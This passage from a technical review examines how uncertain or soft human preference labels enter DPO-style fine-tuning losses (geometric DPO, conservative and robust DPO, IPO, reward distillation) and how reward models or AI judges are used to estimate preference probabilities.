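Training may stop before any of this matters. If a run ends before t = 22, a 70:30 pair has had a smaller gap than a unanimous pair throughout, as smoothing is meant to ensure. We can't convert t exactly to epochs, but measured gaps give a rough idea of how far training goes. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model with ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, using only pairs with a clear winner, and measured an average gap of 8.2 on new pairs of the same kind. Gaps well above 3 can therefore arise in practice. Under the constant-rate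 assumption, raising the base β from 0.1 to 0.3, as geometric DPO did on Plasma Plan, also makes t advance nine times as fast.

The more serious limitation is that real networks share parameters across pairs. If a network represents a pair with a 70:30 preference split and a unanimous pair in the same way, it must give both the same gap.

Conflicting labels can also create a finite target, though not the right one. If p̂ = 0.7 for each of the ten pairs that the network cannot tell apart, seven of which favour the more detailed reply, average support for that reply is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.32. The best common gap is 0.85 with binary labels, whereas smoothed labels give kh = 0.85, so h = 2.1. At the same β, smoothing makes the model more overconfident here, although a larger base β would compensate.

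Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, studied a related case with shared parameters. Their loss multiplies a classifier's score by a different constant for each class, just as smoothing multiplies h by a different k for each pair. They observe that, when all scores are zero, the multiplier has the same effect on the gradient as an ordinary weight on the loss. But they prove that if a linear classifier can fit all its training data and is trained for long enough, the class with the smaller multiplier ends up with the larger margin (its distance from the decision boundary), while ordinary weights no longer influence the solution. The required margins are inversely proportional to the multipliers, which matches the factor of 1/k in the calculation above.

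Kini and colleagues give rare classes the smaller multiplier to widen their margins, and add a constant to the score to correct for the slow start. Smoothing gives the smaller multiplier to contested pairs, even though nobody wants wide margins there.

DPO runs probably don't reach this late phase, because the theorem describes training that continues well after the model has fitted every example. In one of Kini and colleagues' image-classification tests, a model trained using the loss with multipliers had reached only about 93% accuracy on its training data after 200 epochs, and most DPO experiments last for one to four epochs. The reversal is therefore a real risk for small datasets and long runs. For a single pass over a large dataset, the weaker start probably matters more.

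Smoothing therefore mitigates over-optimisation only in a limited sense. Contested pairs influence the model less early in training, especially those it orders wrongly, so more of the early change comes from pairs on which people agree. The gap can still grow without limit for any pair, and the benefit depends on stopping training in time and on not raising the base β so far that contested pairs regain their early influence.

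### Should an even pair be ignored or balanced?

In geometric DPO, a pair with p̂ = 0.5 contributes nothing to training, as if someone had deleted it from the dataset. Many developers do delete such pairs or never create them. Chen and colleagues mention the developers of the Qwen2 models, who sampled several replies to each prompt and paired the best with the worst.

The alternative is to treat an even pair as evidence that neither output deserves a higher reward than the other. A simple way to do so is to count the pair once in each direction:

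L = −½ · log σ(h) − ½ · log σ(−h).

This is also the cDPO loss at p̂ = 0.5. Its minimum is again ln 2, but now only at h = 0. Its derivative is ½ · tanh(h/2), which is zero at h = 0, 0.38 at h = 2 and 0.49 at h = 5. Gradient descent therefore pushes a gap in either direction back towards zero.

When two answers are equally liked, cDPO balances their implicit rewards, which measure change from the reference model. If the reference model makes one answer eight times as likely as the other, balancing preserves that ratio. Chen and colleagues derive that the ideal DPO model keeps the reference model's odds on a tied pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* is therefore inaccurate in saying that cDPO forces the likelihoods of two equally good answers to be balanced. It also objects that this balancing may cause unnecessary updates. A tied pair causes no update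 at the start of training, when h = 0, and causes one only after training on other pairs has made the two implicit rewards differ.

Such gaps do occur, and they can be very large. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence for Chinese–English translation and scored their quality automatically. The two translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the best and worst formed a clear pair. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured h on new pairs. The results below are for β = 0.1.

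| Training | Gap on clear pairs, mean ± standard deviation | Gap on tied pairs, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties labelled as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, ties labelled as ties | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson loss, ties labelled as ties | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The model trained without ties had no consistent bias on tied pairs, as the mean near zero indicates. On individual ties, however, it usually had an extreme preference for one translation, with an implied probability close to 0 or 1. Leaving tied pairs out of training does not keep the model's preferences on them even, because training on other pairs changes the same parameters.

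The effect on quality depended on how the loss treated ties. Labelling them as wins made ordinary DPO worse at both translation and summarisation, at nearly every distance from the reference model. This supports reducing the influence of even pairs, as smoothing does. But the losses based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which push the gap on a tie towards zero, performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model. At the same distance from the reference model, they performed better.

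That comparison is the most direct evidence for balancing ties rather than ignoring them, but the two losses also treat clear wins differently from DPO, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the ties. With the Rao–Kupper rule for classifying new pairs, the model trained with that loss recognised 72% of ties, compared with 33% for DPO trained on clear pairs. Its accuracy on clear pairs was lower, at 75% compared with 87%.

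Evenly matched pairs are most informative when the reason for the tie is known. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use them to correct a model that has learned to reward an irrelevant feature, such as the number of emojis in a reply. They take a winning response, change only that feature, and train on the original and altered versions as a pair with a randomly chosen winner. If the model favours emojis, these pairs reduce that preference on average. Geometric DPO would give them k = 0, so they would not correct the model.

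One test used a small Llama model that recommended one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, also predicted the better hotel in the training data. In the test data, that correlation was reversed. Adding 500 randomly chosen ties to the training data gave an accuracy of 74.6%, while adding the 500 ties on which the model had the widest gaps gave 92.1%. On a similar task with emojis, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%. Ties with wide gaps help more because, by the tanh formula, a tie with h = 0 contributes no gradient.

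Balancing a tie does not always help. Moya and colleagues show that some ties make a simplified model rely more on irrelevant features, because the rest of the model adjusts in response. They built their ties artificially, so they knew the two versions were equally good. They leave open how to find reliable ties in ordinary preference data.

On such data, the benefit appears to be smaller. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO sorts labels into correct, reversed and tied during training, and penalises the size of the gap on ties. This penalty is harsher than the two-way loss because its force is at least ½ however small the gap. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method had an average win rate of 59.0% against ordinary DPO, compared with 57.6% without the tie category and 53.4% for a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs. The tie category thus accounted for only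 1.4 points of the 5.6-point advantage over reweighting, and a difference that small between single training runs could be due to chance.

When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose to 68.5%. This shows how badly DPO handles ties labelled as wins, but not whether balancing the ties is better than leaving them out.

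The choice also depends on why people are split. If half of them firmly prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, ignoring the pair leaves answer length to be determined by the rest of the data, where a slight preference for long answers could make the model write them for everyone. Balancing keeps the reference model's mixture of short and long answers, which may be fairer, but the result depends on how good the reference model is.

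Errors in p̂ are a reason to ignore near-even pairs rather than balance them. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one output but the estimate is 0.5. If training on other pairs has correctly produced a gap of 1.39, balancing this pair pushes the gap towards zero with a weight of 0.3, whereas ignoring it only wastes a label. Such errors are easy to make, since a 5:5 vote is compatible with a true share anywhere between 24% and 76%. Balancing therefore makes most sense for pairs that are even by construction or have a great many votes.

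## Taking preference probabilities from a reward model

Most datasets have one vote per pair, so a smoothing method has to estimate p̂ from something else. SmPO-Diffusion uses PickScore, a reward model for images, while the experiments with geometric DPO use a language model as a judge. Both approaches replace the human label as well as soften it. This helps only if the substitute predicts both which output people prefer and how much they agree.

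### From two scores to a smoothing factor

Lu and colleagues label the 851,293 pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of pictures that people compared on a website. PickScore first scores both pictures against the prompt. The picture with the higher score becomes the winner, whichever one the person chose. The next step rescales each score r by the range of the whole dataset:

r′ = (r − r_max) / (r_max − r_min),

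where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest scores of any picture in the data. The rescaled scores run from −1 to 0. A softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of both exponentials, then gives the label:

α/γ = exp(r′_w) / (exp(r′_w) + exp(r′_l)) = σ(g),

where g = r′_w − r′_l. Since r_max cancels in the subtraction, g is simply the difference between the two scores as a fraction of the dataset's range.

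That fraction cannot exceed 1, so α/γ lies between 0.5 and σ(1), or about 0.731. A pair on which everyone agrees cannot get a higher label than that. The smoothing factor is

k = γ · (2σ(g) − 1) = γ · tanh(g/2).

With γ = 10, k ranges from 0 to about 4.6 and passes 1 at g ≈ 0.20. Any pair with a wider gap starts training with a larger gradient than it would in ordinary DPO at the same β.

For example, suppose the scores in a dataset run from 15 to 25. The last two columns of the table give a pair's weight in the gradient, k · σ(−kh).

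| Scores | Rescaled scores | g | α/γ | k | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.0 and 20.5 | −0.40 and −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 22.0 and 20.0 | −0.30 and −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.498 | 0.120 |
| 23.0 and 17.0 | −0.20 and −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.646 | 2.91 | 1.457 | 0.009 |

Ordinary DPO would give all three pairs a weight of 0.5 at the start and 0.119 at h = 2. The second pair has almost the same weights as under ordinary DPO, although its label suggests a 55:45 split. The third pair starts with nearly three times the ordinary weight, but its weight is almost zero by h = 2.

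The softmax has little effect because tanh(g/2) is close to g/2 when g is between 0 and 1. This means k is close to 5g and never more than 8% below it. In practice, SmPO-Diffusion multiplies h by a number roughly proportional to the difference in PickScore.

The labels also depend on the pictures with the highest and lowest scores in the dataset. Adding one very bad picture with a score of 12.5 would widen the range from 10 to 12.5 and lower k for the second pair from 1.00 to 0.80. The k values for all other pairs would fall by about the same proportion, so a larger γ could compensate, but a γ tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

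Amplifying clear pairs seems to matter for the results. With γ = 2, k cannot exceed 0.92, so smoothing can only shrink the gap. When Lu and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the images had a median PickScore of 21.71, compared with 21.87 for the same method with binary labels and 22.08 for smoothing with γ = 10.

### How PickScore learned its scores

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, along with the website and the first version of the dataset. A visitor to the site writes a prompt, sees two pictures, and chooses one or declares a tie. A new picture then replaces the rejected one, and the visitor chooses again. The person who wrote the prompt therefore judges each pair, rather than a paid annotator. The version of the dataset used for training had 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 people.

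The scoring network is a version of CLIP, which converts texts and images into lists of numbers (vectors) that point in similar directions when the text fits the image. Its score for a picture y and a prompt x is

s(x, y) = T · (E_txt(x) · E_img(y)),

where the two E's are the vectors for the text and the image, the dot between them is their inner product, and T is a scaling constant that the network learns.

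Training adjusts the network so that a softmax of the two scores matches the person's choice. The target is (1, 0) if the person chose the first picture, (0, 1) if they chose the second and (0.5, 0.5) if they called it a tie. For a clear choice, the loss is −log σ(s_w − s_l), the usual Bradley–Terry loss for a reward model. For a tie, the loss equals the two-way loss from the previous section up to a constant, and it pushes the two scores together. Comparisons from prompts with many examples get less weight, so that a few popular prompts do not dominate.

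Training PickScore took 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each. The total of 512,000 is less than one pass through the data, so the model had little opportunity to memorise individual votes. Kirstain and colleagues kept the version that most often chose the right picture on validation data, and did not select for the quality of its probabilities.

Because of this training, the difference between two PickScores can be read directly as log-odds. If the winner's score is higher by 2, the model predicts that 88% of people would choose it. Dividing by the range of the dataset discards that scale. The next table compares the two readings for the three pairs above.

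| Score difference | PickScore's own probability, p | 2p − 1 | SmPO label, α/γ | SmPO factor, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.24 | 0.512 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 0.550 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.646 | 2.91 |

The third column is the smoothing factor that geometric DPO would use with PickScore's own probabilities. For the first pair it almost equals k, because multiplying by γ = 10 undoes the division by a range of 10. A different range would require a different γ for the values to match. On pairs with a clearer preference, the two values differ more, because 2p − 1 levels off at 1 while k keeps rising.

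α/γ is therefore better regarded as a step in computing a weight than as an estimate of how many people prefer the winner. The distinction matters little in SmPO-Diffusion's loss, because only k enters it. It would matter more in conservative DPO, which trains the model's implied probability towards the label. For the third pair, the target would be 65%, whereas PickScore's estimate is 99.8%.

### The case for overwriting the human choice

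Lu and colleagues use a scorer because reward models agree well with people and make new annotation unnecessary, and because PickScore's labels amount to a cleaned version of the Pick-a-Pic data.

The evidence that PickScore agrees with users is strongest for averages over many pictures. Kirstain and colleagues compared 45 combinations of image generators and settings, and PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking from users' choices. On single pairs, PickScore predicted the user's choice with an accuracy of 70.5%, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. This measure awards half a point when exactly one of the prediction and the user's answer is a tie. The test set had only 500 examples, so the standard error is up to two percentage points and the lead over the experts could be due to chance. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers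 who did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

Estimating preference probabilities with a reward model takes less work than collecting repeated human votes. Lu and colleagues count 5.3 GPU hours for training PickScore, out of 41.3 for their whole method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas ten human votes on every pair in the dataset would require 8.5 million judgements. However, PickScore depends on more than half a million judgements that people had already made, and a new subject or a change in taste would require more.

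The third reason implies that the original votes are less useful than the scores. Suppose PickScore's probabilities are correct. When the scores differ by 0.5, 38% of users will choose the picture with the lower score, and relabelling reverses all of those votes. It reverses 12% of votes when the scores differ by 2, and almost none when they differ by 6. Most reversals therefore occur in pairs with a small k.

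Under the same assumption, geometric DPO and random binary labels give the same average push at the start of training. For a 70:30 pair, random binary labels give an average push of 0.2 towards the more popular picture (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5). Geometric DPO's push, k/2, is also 0.2, but it doesn't vary randomly between votes.

SmPO-Diffusion departs from this equivalence on clear pairs, where k can be several times 2p − 1. When PickScore is confident and wrong, training also pushes the model away from the picture the person chose, with more force than ordinary DPO would apply to any label. Some of these errors are probably systematic, so averaging over more pairs would not remove them. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chooses the more attractive picture, sometimes even when it is less faithful to the prompt. If a person asked for a plain diagram and chose one, the relabelled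 data might still favour a glossy illustration.

Some of the information in the votes cannot help a generator in any case. A user may prefer one picture because of an intention that the prompt does not mention, and neither PickScore nor a generator that receives only the prompt can predict that choice.

Overwriting also complicates the comparison with binary labels. When Lu and colleagues turn on smoothing, they change each pair's weight and, for some pairs, the winner. Training on PickScore's winners with k = 1 throughout would separate the two effects.

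### One scorer in place of many people

A reward model trained on thousands of people's votes still gives each picture a single score. As with other Bradley–Terry rewards fitted to pooled votes, ordering outputs by this score tends to match ordering them by Borda count. Fang and colleagues note that disagreement between people can appear only as a smaller difference in reward.

If people split 60:40 between two pictures, a perfectly trained scorer gives the pictures scores that differ by 0.41, whether people find them nearly equal or are firmly divided, for example between a photograph and a cartoon. If the range is 10, SmPO-Diffusion gives the pair a label of 0.51 and a k of 0.2 in both cases.

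The original data contains some of the missing information. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these records to learn a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding out 50 pairs per user for testing. Someone who chose cartoons in all forty comparisons evidently has a settled taste, but that pattern is lost when a scorer shared by all users replaces the individual choices.

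Using a different scorer changes whose tastes or which qualities count. For example, a scorer for visual beauty favours attractive pictures over faithful ones. But each picture still gets only a single score.

### Soft labels from an AI judge

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* gets its labels by asking a language model, PaLM 2-L, to compare two texts. The prompt contains the context, the two outputs, numbered (1) and (2), and the words "The more preferable output is:". The judge does not need to write an answer. The method reads off the log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that it assigns to "(1)" and "(2)" as the next token, and computes

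p = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂)).

Language models often favour an output because of its position. The method therefore asks the model again with the outputs in the opposite order and averages each output's two probabilities. If the model chooses based only on position, giving 90% to whichever output comes first, each output averages 50%.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders does not fully correct the bias when the judge also has a real preference. Suppose the judge's log-odds favour output A by 2 on its merits, and favour whichever output comes first by another 2. The judge then gives A a probability of 98% when A comes first (log-odds of 4) and 50% when it comes second (log-odds of 0). The average is 74%, but without the bias it would be 88%, so the smoothing factor is 0.48 instead of 0.76. Averaging the log-odds would give exactly 2 and remove the bias in this example, though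 real position effects may not be so regular.

The larger problem is that the probability measures how sure one model is about its next token, which need not match how many people prefer the output. On the original pairs in popular datasets, including the Reddit summaries and the Anthropic dialogues, most of PaLM 2-L's labels were between 0.95 and 1. Halpern and colleagues analysed 3,217 Reddit pairs with an average of 7.6 human votes each and found that the majority's share averaged 84%, which somewhat overstates the true agreement because there were so few votes per pair. The comparison is rough because the two sets of pairs are not identical, but it suggests that PaLM 2-L was considerably more certain than people were.

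With labels so close to 1, geometric DPO would hardly differ from DPO. The paper therefore created new pairs by matching winning responses from the original data with responses from PaLM 2-L. These pairs produced more labels between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper also took the binary labels for the DPO baseline from the judge, which makes the comparison between losses fairer than in SmPO-Diffusion. But neither set of labels includes human votes, and the paper leaves tests with real votes to future work because of their cost.

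### Several reward models or several people

Another option is to take a vote among several reward models. If three out of four score the first output higher, p̂ is 0.75. Halpern and colleagues train such a group in stages. The first model learns to match the vote shares in the data, and each later one learns from the group's remaining errors. After each stage, the method readjusts the weight of each model's vote. They prove that on the order of 1/ε models are enough to keep the group's average squared error at or below ε, however many people the data represents.

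In tests on four datasets, two to four models were often enough to predict vote shares better than any single model that always gives one output in a pair a probability of 1. But a single model can also beat this baseline if it outputs probabilities between 0 and 1. On a 70:30 pair, a model that gives the majority choice a probability of 1 has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, while a Bradley–Terry model that outputs 0.7 has an error of zero. The tests therefore show that a small group can represent disagreement, but not that it gives better preference probabilities than one well-fitted model.

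A group of reward models can also show how preferences on different pairs are related. One model may consistently score short answers higher and another long ones, so the two can disagree on a pair without either scoring its answers as equal. Geometric DPO would lose this information by reducing the group's votes to one p̂ per pair.

The method also needs to be trained on real vote shares. If developers instead trained several models on the same majority labels from different random starting points, the models' predictions would differ mainly where the data constrained them least. Pairs unlike those in the training data would then get a p̂ near 0.5, even if people were unanimous about them.

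Real votes measure preference probabilities directly, but three or four per pair are too few for a precise estimate. A sensible compromise would be to collect many votes on a sample of pairs, use them to correct a scorer's probabilities, and apply the corrected scorer to the rest. The simplest correction divides all score differences by one constant, chosen to fit the votes. SmPO-Diffusion also divides by a constant, but takes it from the extremes of the dataset rather than from votes.

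### Are reward models' probabilities accurate?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives one answer in a pair a 70% chance of being preferred, that answer should be preferred about 70% of the time. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested this for reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four answers to a question and should score the correct one highest. They converted the four scores into probabilities with a softmax, grouped similar predictions, and measured the gap between each group's average prediction and its actual success rate.

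More accurate reward models were generally better calibrated. The correlation was strongest for safety and for recognising off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two areas a small error can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

These results are for questions with correct answers. A good reward model should be almost certain that a correct sum beats a wrong one, but that is no evidence about its probabilities for two poems, where readers may disagree. Calibration alone is also a weak requirement. If the response a scorer ranks higher wins 70% of all comparisons, giving every pair a label of 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, but every pair would then have the same k, and the labels would not separate contested pairs from clear ones.

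Fang and colleagues also tested the Bradley–Terry models they trained for comparison on a second benchmark, PPE-P. These results are more direct evidence about human preferences, because PPE-P consists of people's choices between chatbot replies. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

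| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, vote shares | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority labels | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

On PPE-P, all four models chose the preferred reply more often than chance, but their probabilities were so extreme that three of them had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction of 50%. Training on vote shares reduced this problem but did not remove it. The replies in PPE-P come from a different source than the training data, which is often also the case when a developer uses an existing scorer to label a new dataset.

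The most relevant question for smoothing is whether the reward difference shrinks when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined this on 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. They trained one model to predict the average helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 and recorded the difference between its scores for the two replies in each pair.

| How annotators judged the pair | Average difference in reward |
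|---|---|
| Agreed on the better reply | 1.57 |
| Mostly saw a tie | 0.86 |
| Favoured different replies | 1.22 |
| Strongly favoured different replies | 1.34 |

If k were proportional to this difference, as it nearly is in SmPO-Diffusion, a typical tie would have 45% less influence at the start of training than a pair on which people agreed, while a strongly divided pair would have only 15% less. Reward differences therefore seem fairly useful for identifying pairs that people consider nearly equal, but poor for identifying those on which people firmly disagree.

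Larger reward models were not obviously better. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the public model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84%. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 76%. Training smaller models on every individual vote instead of the majority label made their probabilities more moderate, but Zhang and colleagues found that the models still gave similar probabilities whether annotators were divided or agreed. Language models used as judges had a similar fault, as they consistently picked a winner when people were split.

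These tests all used text. Researchers could use the ten-person rankings in HPD v2 to check PickScore in the same way, by comparing its score differences with the share of people who preferred each picture. Lu and colleagues' evaluation uses automatic scores and six people's opinions of the finished images, but does not include this comparison.

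## Other ways to put uncertain preferences into the loss

An estimated preference probability can enter the loss in several ways, and these produce different models even when the estimate is exact. For example, if 70% of people prefer the winner of a pair, the Bradley–Terry model puts the reward gap at ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Geometric DPO gives this pair a smoothing factor of 0.4, and the implicit reward gap h then grows for as long as training lasts. Several other methods stop the gap at a finite value, though not always at 0.85.

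### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers behind DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It averages the loss under the given label and the loss under the reversed label. For the 70:30 pair,

L = −0.7 · log σ(h) − 0.3 · log σ(−h),

and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.7 − σ(h). The loss falls from 0.693 at h = 0 to 0.611 at h = 0.85 and then rises again. This is the same as the average DPO loss over a 70:30 split of votes.

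cDPO and geometric DPO both start with a weight of p̂ − 0.5 at h = 0, and their weights differ only once the gap changes. If the model orders the pair wrongly, at h = −2, cDPO corrects it with a weight of 0.58, about twice the 0.28 of geometric DPO. At h = 2, geometric DPO still widens the gap with a weight of 0.12, while cDPO narrows it with a weight of 0.18.

Mitchell's version of cDPO uses one smoothing rate for the whole dataset. With a rate of 0.3, every pair has a target of 0.85, including pairs on which everyone agrees. This limits the gap but uses no information about where people disagree. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares its own method with a version of cDPO that has a separate p̂ for each pair. Experiments on cDPO may use either version, and results for one may not hold for the other.

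### Robust DPO and mistaken labels

The 30% may be mistakes rather than people with a different preference. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that a known share ε of the labels is reversed at random, and shows that cDPO is the wrong correction for this.

In the earlier example of mistaken labels, 70% of people prefer an output and a quarter of the labels are wrong, so 60% of the labels favour that output. Ordinary DPO, given enough labels, would settle at an implied probability of 60%. Setting the smoothing rate in cDPO to a quarter applies the same noise a second time and lowers the target to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%, which is further from the true figure of 70%.

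Robust DPO subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

L = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(h) + ε · log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

If A is the DPO loss under the correct label and B is the loss under the reversed one, a correct label contributes ((1 − ε)A − εB) / (1 − 2ε) to the robust DPO loss. A reversed label contributes the same expression with A and B exchanged. Averaging the two with probabilities 1 − ε and ε cancels B and leaves A. In the example, robust DPO with ε = 0.25 has the correct target of 70%.

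The cancellation needs many labels. For one pair with ε = 0.3, the weight in the gradient is σ(−h) + 0.75, which starts at 1.25 and never falls below 0.75. The loss also has no lower limit, and is −1.37 at h = 2. If a network can memorise each pair separately, this loss therefore pushes it to widen the gap more strongly than ordinary DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simple class of models and data that covers the possible outputs well, that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 6.25 times as much at ε = 0.3 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

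They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and they reversed 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on the correct labels also scored 0.99.

This test suits robust DPO unusually well because the errors were random, as the loss assumes, and Chowdhury and colleagues had removed pairs with nearly equal scores. If cDPO used the same rate of 0.4, its target on a pair with a certain winner was only 52%, so its poor result is unsurprising. On the Anthropic dialogues, with ε set to 0.1, robust DPO improved the win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

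When people really disagree, robust DPO does the opposite of smoothing. If everyone labels correctly but 30% of people have a different taste, setting ε = 0.3 makes the method treat the majority's view as unanimous. The method also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a reversal vary from pair to pair, and *RE-PO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct and reweights the loss accordingly. Both come closer to using a separate p̂ for each pair, but their probabilities measure whether the label is correct, not what share of people agree with it.

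### IPO and its soft version

IPO avoids the infinite rewards that Bradley–Terry assigns to unanimous preferences. It maximises the probability that an output beats a randomly chosen alternative. Because this probability cannot exceed 1, the penalty for moving away from the reference model always has some effect.

In the original scaling, the loss for a pair is (h − 0.5)², up to a constant factor. The (h − 1)² given earlier differs only in how it defines β. A binary label thus sets a target of 0.5 for every pair, including the 70:30 one. Conservative IPO replaces this with (2p̂ − 1)/2, which is 0.2 for the 70:30 pair:

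L = (h − 0.2)².

The weight in the gradient is 2 · (0.2 − h), which starts at 0.4 and becomes negative once h exceeds the target of 0.2. Averaging the binary IPO loss over seven votes for the winner and three for the loser gives the same loss plus a constant.

A target of 0.2 would imply a 55% preference under Bradley–Terry, but h does not have that meaning in IPO. The targets rise linearly from 0 to 0.5 as p̂ goes from 0.5 to 1, so they are much less sensitive than cDPO's to errors in p̂ near 1. If p̂ is 0.99 when the true value is 0.95, the target rises from 0.45 to 0.49 in conservative IPO and from 2.9 to 4.6 in cDPO.

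The drawback is that the result depends on which outputs the dataset compares. In their analysis of sampling, Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling pairs guarantees that IPO gives the highest probability to an output that beats every other by majority vote. In the earlier example, 60% of people rank three outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by majority vote, but IPO favours B if the dataset samples all three equally often. IPO puts A first only if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled outputs. Chen and colleagues also prove that this problem disappears when preferences strengthen consistently along a ranking, as they do under Bradley–Terry.

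Fisch and colleagues found another oddity in binary IPO. If A beats B and B beats C in the data, the best gap between A and C is 1. Adding a comparison in which A beats C should strengthen the case for A, but it reduces the gap to 0.67, because the new pair also has a target of 0.5.

### Reward distillation

A reward model's scores need not become probabilities at all. Fisch and colleagues train the implicit reward gap to equal the reward model's gap:

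L = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − h)².

Fisch and colleagues call this reward distillation. If the reward model scores the two outputs 0.85 apart, the loss for the 70:30 pair is (0.85 − h)², the weight is 2 · (0.85 − h), and the target is the same as in cDPO. The pairs do not need labels, so a developer can generate new pairs and score them in advance. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible output, the model that minimises the loss also maximises the RLHF objective for that reward. Binary IPO, in the (h − 1)² form, is the special case in which every winner has a reward of 1 and every loser 0.

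cDPO and reward distillation have the same target, but they push h towards it with different strengths. Suppose a reward model scores the two responses in a pair 6 apart, which corresponds to a preference probability of 99.8%. When h has reached 3, cDPO has almost stopped moving it, with a weight of 0.045, while reward distillation still has a weight of 6. Reward distillation therefore reproduces exaggerated reward gaps much more faithfully than cDPO does, and reward models often produce such gaps.

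The next table gives the weight of the 70:30 pair in each method. Losses with a squared term have a different scale from the others, so only the signs and stopping points can be compared between the two kinds.

| Method | Weight at h = −2 | Weight at h = 0 | Weight at h = 2 | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, binary label | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | no finite gap |
| Geometric DPO | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | no finite gap |
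| cDPO | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.87 | no finite gap |
| IPO (squared) | 5.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Conservative IPO (squared) | 4.4 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 0.2 |
| Reward distillation (squared) | 5.7 | 1.7 | −2.3 | 0.85 |

Fisch and colleagues tested reward distillation on the Reddit summaries after deliberately biasing the training data by length. They varied the share of training pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. A separate reward model labelled all the pairs and later judged the results. When the longer summary won in half the training pairs or fewer, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO. The best version in this range used five reward models with different length biases. It matched whichever of them was closest to the current model and added a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

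On the Anthropic helpfulness data, which had no added bias, a single distilled reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of direct comparisons. The version with five reward models won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. So the benefit seems to come mainly from correcting biased data. Choosing the biases for the five reward models also requires knowing beforehand what the bias is likely to be.

### Does a better fit give better outputs?

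cDPO stops where the model's implied probability equals p̂, which makes it look well suited to genuine disagreement. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that this is a weakness, because a language model has to produce a good output, not predict how people would vote. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so only the peak of the distribution matters. If the training data is concentrated on poor outputs, a model that fits the preferences perfectly can still have its peak there. The paper calls this an objective mismatch and reports that in its tests cDPO predicted preferences best but generated worse text than geometric DPO.

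The first premise, that cDPO fits the preferences, is correct for a pair that the network can fit separately. The second, that a perfect fit can leave a poor output ranked highest, is also correct, as Yang and colleagues showed in their objection to DPO, because a perfect fit only multiplies the reference model's odds of the winner over the loser by (p̂ / (1 − p̂))^(1/β).

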